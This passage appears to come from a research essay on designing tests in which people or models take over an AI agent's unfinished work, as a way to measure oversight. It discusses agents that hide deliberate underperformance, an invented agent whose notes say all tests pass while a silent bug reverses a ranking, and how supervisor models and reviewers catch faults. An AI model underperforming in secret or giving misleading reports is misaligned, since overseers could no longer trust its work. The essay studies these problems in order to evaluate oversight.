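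An average would hide serious failures. If a successor met each of the five criteria 95 percent of the time, and failures were independent, it would meet all five in only 77 percent of takeovers. The average and the share of fully successful tasks can also move in opposite directions. In the study by Li and colleagues, giving Kimi K2 a structured record instead of the end of the transcript lowered its average score by 3.3 points, but the model met every criterion on 67 more of the 739 tasks.

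The list should stay short, because if a successor can fail the test over an untidy heading in the final report, the share of safe takeovers no longer measures safety.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a team wants to compare two language models, X and Y, on 1,000 questions. Its instructions are to count a missing answer as wrong. X answers every question and gets 700 right. Y gets 600 right and 200 wrong, and runs out of time on the other 200. The correct scores are therefore 70 percent for X and 60 percent for Y.

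An agent is building the evaluation pipeline, the series of programs that sends the questions to the models, grades the answers and produces a table. It has already paid for all 2,000 model calls. But its program for loading the results drops every incomplete record without warning, so the agent calculates Y's score from 800 questions and gets 75 percent, and Y now appears to be the better model. The agent wrote in its notes that all tests pass, which is true, because the test data contains no incomplete records.

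The agent stops before adding error bars and producing the final table. Emil takes over one copy of the project and Farah another.

Emil reads the notes and runs the tests. When asked what is wrong, he says he has found nothing. He adds the error bars and produces a clear table that ranks Y above X.

Farah counts the records and finds that 2,000 go into the loading program but only 1,800 come out. She correctly explains the effect and repairs the program. Then she notices that the grader accepts "1/2" when the expected answer is 0.5. The team asked for this, but she thinks it is too lenient and makes the grader accept only exact matches. Her table puts X and Y in the right order, at 64 and 56 percent, but both scores are wrong.

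| Score | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the state of the work | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Named the planted fault | No | Yes |
| Completed the remaining work | Yes | Yes |
| Left no inherited fault in the result | No | Yes |
| Kept sound parts working | Yes | No |
| Repeated no completed outside action | Yes | Yes |
| Stayed within the limits | Yes | Yes |
| Criteria met | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
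| Safe takeover | No | No |
| Time | 50 minutes | 130 minutes |

Emil and Farah both average 80 percent across the five criteria, although Emil needs help finding faults and Farah needs to leave sound code alone. The sound twin, where the loading program counts missing answers as wrong, would separate them further. Someone who worked like Farah would probably break the grader again, while someone who worked like Emil would finish safely without having checked anything important. For that reason too, the catch rate has to appear beside the share of safe takeovers.

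Choices like this can change real rankings. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash used up its output budget on seven of them without giving an answer. They had decided to score such cases as zero, which put Gemini fourth, but it would have ranked first if they had left those cases out. Designers of a handover test would make the same mistake as the invented agent if they dropped participants who never finished.

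### What the error rates mean in use

Pairing makes half of the checkpoints faulty, but the share of faulty work outside the test may be very different. A newcomer who does well in the test can therefore still make bad decisions in practice.

Suppose 30 percent of inherited projects are faulty, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 0.76 and a false alarm rate of 0.66. These are the rates of the automatic review procedure that Guo and colleagues tested. Out of all projects, the reviewer correctly rejects 0.30 × 0.76, or 0.228, and wrongly rejects 0.70 × 0.66, or 0.462. The share of its rejections that are right is

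0.228 / (0.228 + 0.462) = 0.228 / 0.690, or about 33 percent.

If someone rejected projects at random, 30 percent of the rejections would be correct, so this reviewer is barely better than chance. Of the projects it does not reject, 23 percent are faulty.

The next table compares it with an imaginary reviewer that catches only 60 percent of faults but has a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Share of projects that are faulty | Rejections that are right: 76% catch, 66% false alarms | Rejections that are right: 60% catch, 5% false alarms |
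|---|---|---|
| 74% | 77% | 97% |
| 50% | 54% | 92% |
| 30% | 33% | 84% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |

The procedure looks fairly useful in the first row, which uses about the same share of faulty work as the test set of Guo and colleagues, but its error rates are the same in every row. The second reviewer misses four in ten faults, so whether it is the better choice also depends on how much harm a missed fault does. If one missed fault could cause a disaster, a team might accept many false alarms, but only if it has time to investigate them before anyone tries to repair sound work.

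An auditor that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise some in later use. Mohammadi's best auditor raised none on 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of runs were faulty, only 55 percent of its alarms could be correct.

### How many checkpoints the test needs

Suppose the designers want to know whether one kind of successor catches 80 percent of faults and another only 60 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting this one if it exists. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a formula for the number needed in each group:

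n = (1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.8 and p is their average, 0.7. The values 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the chosen risks of error. The result is (1.270 + 0.533)² / 0.04 = 81.3, so each group needs 82 independent faulty checkpoints. Another 82 sound twins per group would be enough to tell a false alarm rate of 20 percent from one of 40 percent.

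Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples. In a medical example, *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses the same formula to calculate that comparing repeat-surgery rates of 5 and 10 percent requires 433 patients per group. A test with 82 checkpoints could easily miss a doubling in the rate of repeated payments.

The calculation assumes that the checkpoints are independent. Checkpoints from the same project may share confusing code, so a successor who fails at one is more likely to fail at the others. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of checkpoints per project and r is the correlation between their results. With three checkpoints per project and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 115 checkpoints instead of 82. The designers need a similar correction when one person takes over several projects.

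The correction is sometimes small, but this has to be checked. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents program computer games, found almost no correlation between tasks in the same game world, though its 84 tasks share only 11 worlds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

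Running the same checkpoint many times doesn't solve the problem either, because the runs aren't independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests agents' memory with 60 traps and runs each one three times, but correctly counts 60 independent cases, not 180. Repeats are still useful for showing how much of a result is due to chance.

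Giving both kinds of successor the same checkpoints can reduce the number needed. In *OpenGameEval*, a task-by-task comparison of two models could typically detect a difference of 9.2 percentage points, but only a difference of 18.3 points if the comparison ignored which task each result came from. In a handover test, suppose only the stronger successor catches the fault at 25 percent of checkpoints, and only the weaker one catches it at 5 percent. The difference is still 20 points, but about 57 shared checkpoints would be enough.

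### Whether taking over measures oversight

Taking over an agent's work seems to require much of what people do when they supervise an agent. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) identifies three demands on developers: keeping the agent's work in line with what they want, insisting on quality as well as completion, and maintaining their own understanding. A successor who misunderstands the aim, overlooks a fault or cannot follow the code will probably fail a well-designed handover test. People also easily overestimate how well they understand the work, and having them finish it is a stricter test than asking whether they feel in control.

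But someone can oversee work well without being able to finish it. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 percent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked. Noticing these problems doesn't necessarily require the skill to write the code.

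An experiment in *ReplayRCA* supports this objection. A supervisor model watched a run and saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happened. It could replace one action per run, and the original agent did everything else. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the supervisor, the success rate on runs heading for failure rose by 45.5 percentage points over the placebo. It intervened in only 2 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed. The supervisor provided useful oversight without having to take over the project.

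Besides a condition in which successors have to finish the project themselves, a handover test should include one in which they can only approve the work, stop it or give one instruction, and the original agent does the rest. If people do well in this condition but badly when they have to finish the project, they lack the skill to do the work but may still be able to oversee it. The same agent should carry out everybody's instructions, or differences between agents will look like differences between overseers.

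Finding a fault afterwards and preventing it are different abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at repairing failed runs after reading the whole record, gaining 45.2 points. When it had to intervene during the same runs without knowing how they would end, it gained only 30.6 points, the least of the five supervisors. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. A handover comes partway through a run, so a high score for finding faults afterwards wouldn't show that the same person could stop a harmful action while watching live.

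The opposite objection, which is at least as serious, is that a successor can finish a project safely without overseeing anything, as Carla did when she discarded the converted tables and used a commercial tool. A strong model may do the same by rewriting whatever it inherits, and a weak one by trusting a strong predecessor that happened to be right. These safe results are valuable to the project's owner, but they aren't evidence that the successor could have recognised bad work.

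The test deals with this partly by asking the successor to report faults before changing anything, and partly by comparing how often the successor catches faults with how often they raise false alarms on the twins. The restart comparison also shows how much the successor could have achieved alone. If successors catch faults no more often than they raise false alarms, a high share of safe takeovers should not count as evidence of oversight.

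So being able to finish the work is neither necessary for oversight nor enough to prove it. The safe takeover score measures only whether the successor could replace the agent without causing harm. Catches, false alarms and results from the directing condition are better evidence of oversight. Unlike a review alone, the takeover also provides evidence that the successor can act on what they know.

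Working conditions limit how well any of these scores can predict oversight on the job. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, recommends giving responsibility for oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. A test participant who is paid for four hours and allowed to reject everything has more freedom than an employee with twenty minutes and an impatient manager. The designers could give some groups less time, but they can't easily reproduce the pressure to approve a colleague's project.

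### Making the results more realistic

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for Mohammadi's auditor. Before using a planted fault, the designers should check whether a simple program can locate it without understanding the project, as in the audits of failure benchmarks. They should also collect natural faults, have an expert repair one copy of each to make the sound twin, and report results for planted and natural faults separately.

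Natural faults will get harder to collect as agents improve. Canale and Soulis had the more capable Qwen 3.8 Flash make 210 attempts at customer compensation tasks. Only three of its failures recurred reliably enough to consider, and none passed the later selection. Building a test from new agents' mistakes might therefore take thousands of runs, and a test that reused old agents' mistakes could soon be out of date.

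A successor who expects a fault will also search harder than one who has an ordinary job to finish. The students in the study by Balepur and colleagues didn't know beforehand that they would have to answer questions about their code or extend it. A handover test can likewise describe the assignment as finishing a project, if participants agree to learn some details later. Half of them could be explicitly warned of a possible fault, to measure how much a warning helps.

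Asking successors what is wrong warns them that there is a fault. Some should get that question only after they finish, and software should record whether they investigated or repaired the fault before then. People will also become suspicious after their first faulty project, so the main result should use only each person's first takeover, which makes the test more expensive. If the successor is a model, a fresh copy will have no memory of earlier projects, but it may still detect that it is in a test.

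Instructions can affect how well a reviewer detects faults even when the evidence stays the same. Mohammadi showed one model every step of a run but asked it to judge only the final reply. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their clean originals. When told to check each step, it flagged them 100 points more often. Every participant should therefore get the same instructions unless the test is meant to compare instructions.

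Deliberately concealed poor work is harder to imitate. An agent that underperforms without saying so may leave no wrong line of code to find, only a weaker result than it could have achieved. The designers could tell an agent to do mediocre work and make it look sincere, then pair the result with an honest attempt by the same model. They could also restart the same project several times. If the restarts regularly do much better than the inherited work, something is probably wrong with it. But an agent told to hide its lack of effort may behave differently from one that does so unprompted, so a good score on the imitation would be weak evidence about unprompted cases.

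A test with only one takeover can also miss damage that builds up slowly. Li and colleagues suggest passing the same task through several successors and comparing each successor's record of completed actions with what actually happened. If one successor wrongly reports a payment as sent, the next may not send it. A handover test could do this for a few projects, though each extra handover adds to the cost.

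Human testers are likely to be the largest expense. Comparing two groups on 82 faulty checkpoints and 82 sound twins takes 328 takeovers. At four hours each, that is 1,312 hours of skilled work, not counting the time needed to build the projects and check the results. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the second phase of the experiment by Borg and colleagues, the designers would have to assign almost 1,000 takeovers, although paying testers should reduce that number.

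Models can do the first round of testing much more cheaply than people. They can reveal broken checks, ambiguous instructions and faults that nobody could reasonably find, and they can try every combination of successor and record. People are then needed only for the most important comparisons, such as newcomers against people who know the project, with both groups given the same notes. If the money covers only 30 human takeovers per group, the designers should publish the result as a pilot with wide margins of error. Adding thousands of model runs wouldn't make the estimate for people more precise.
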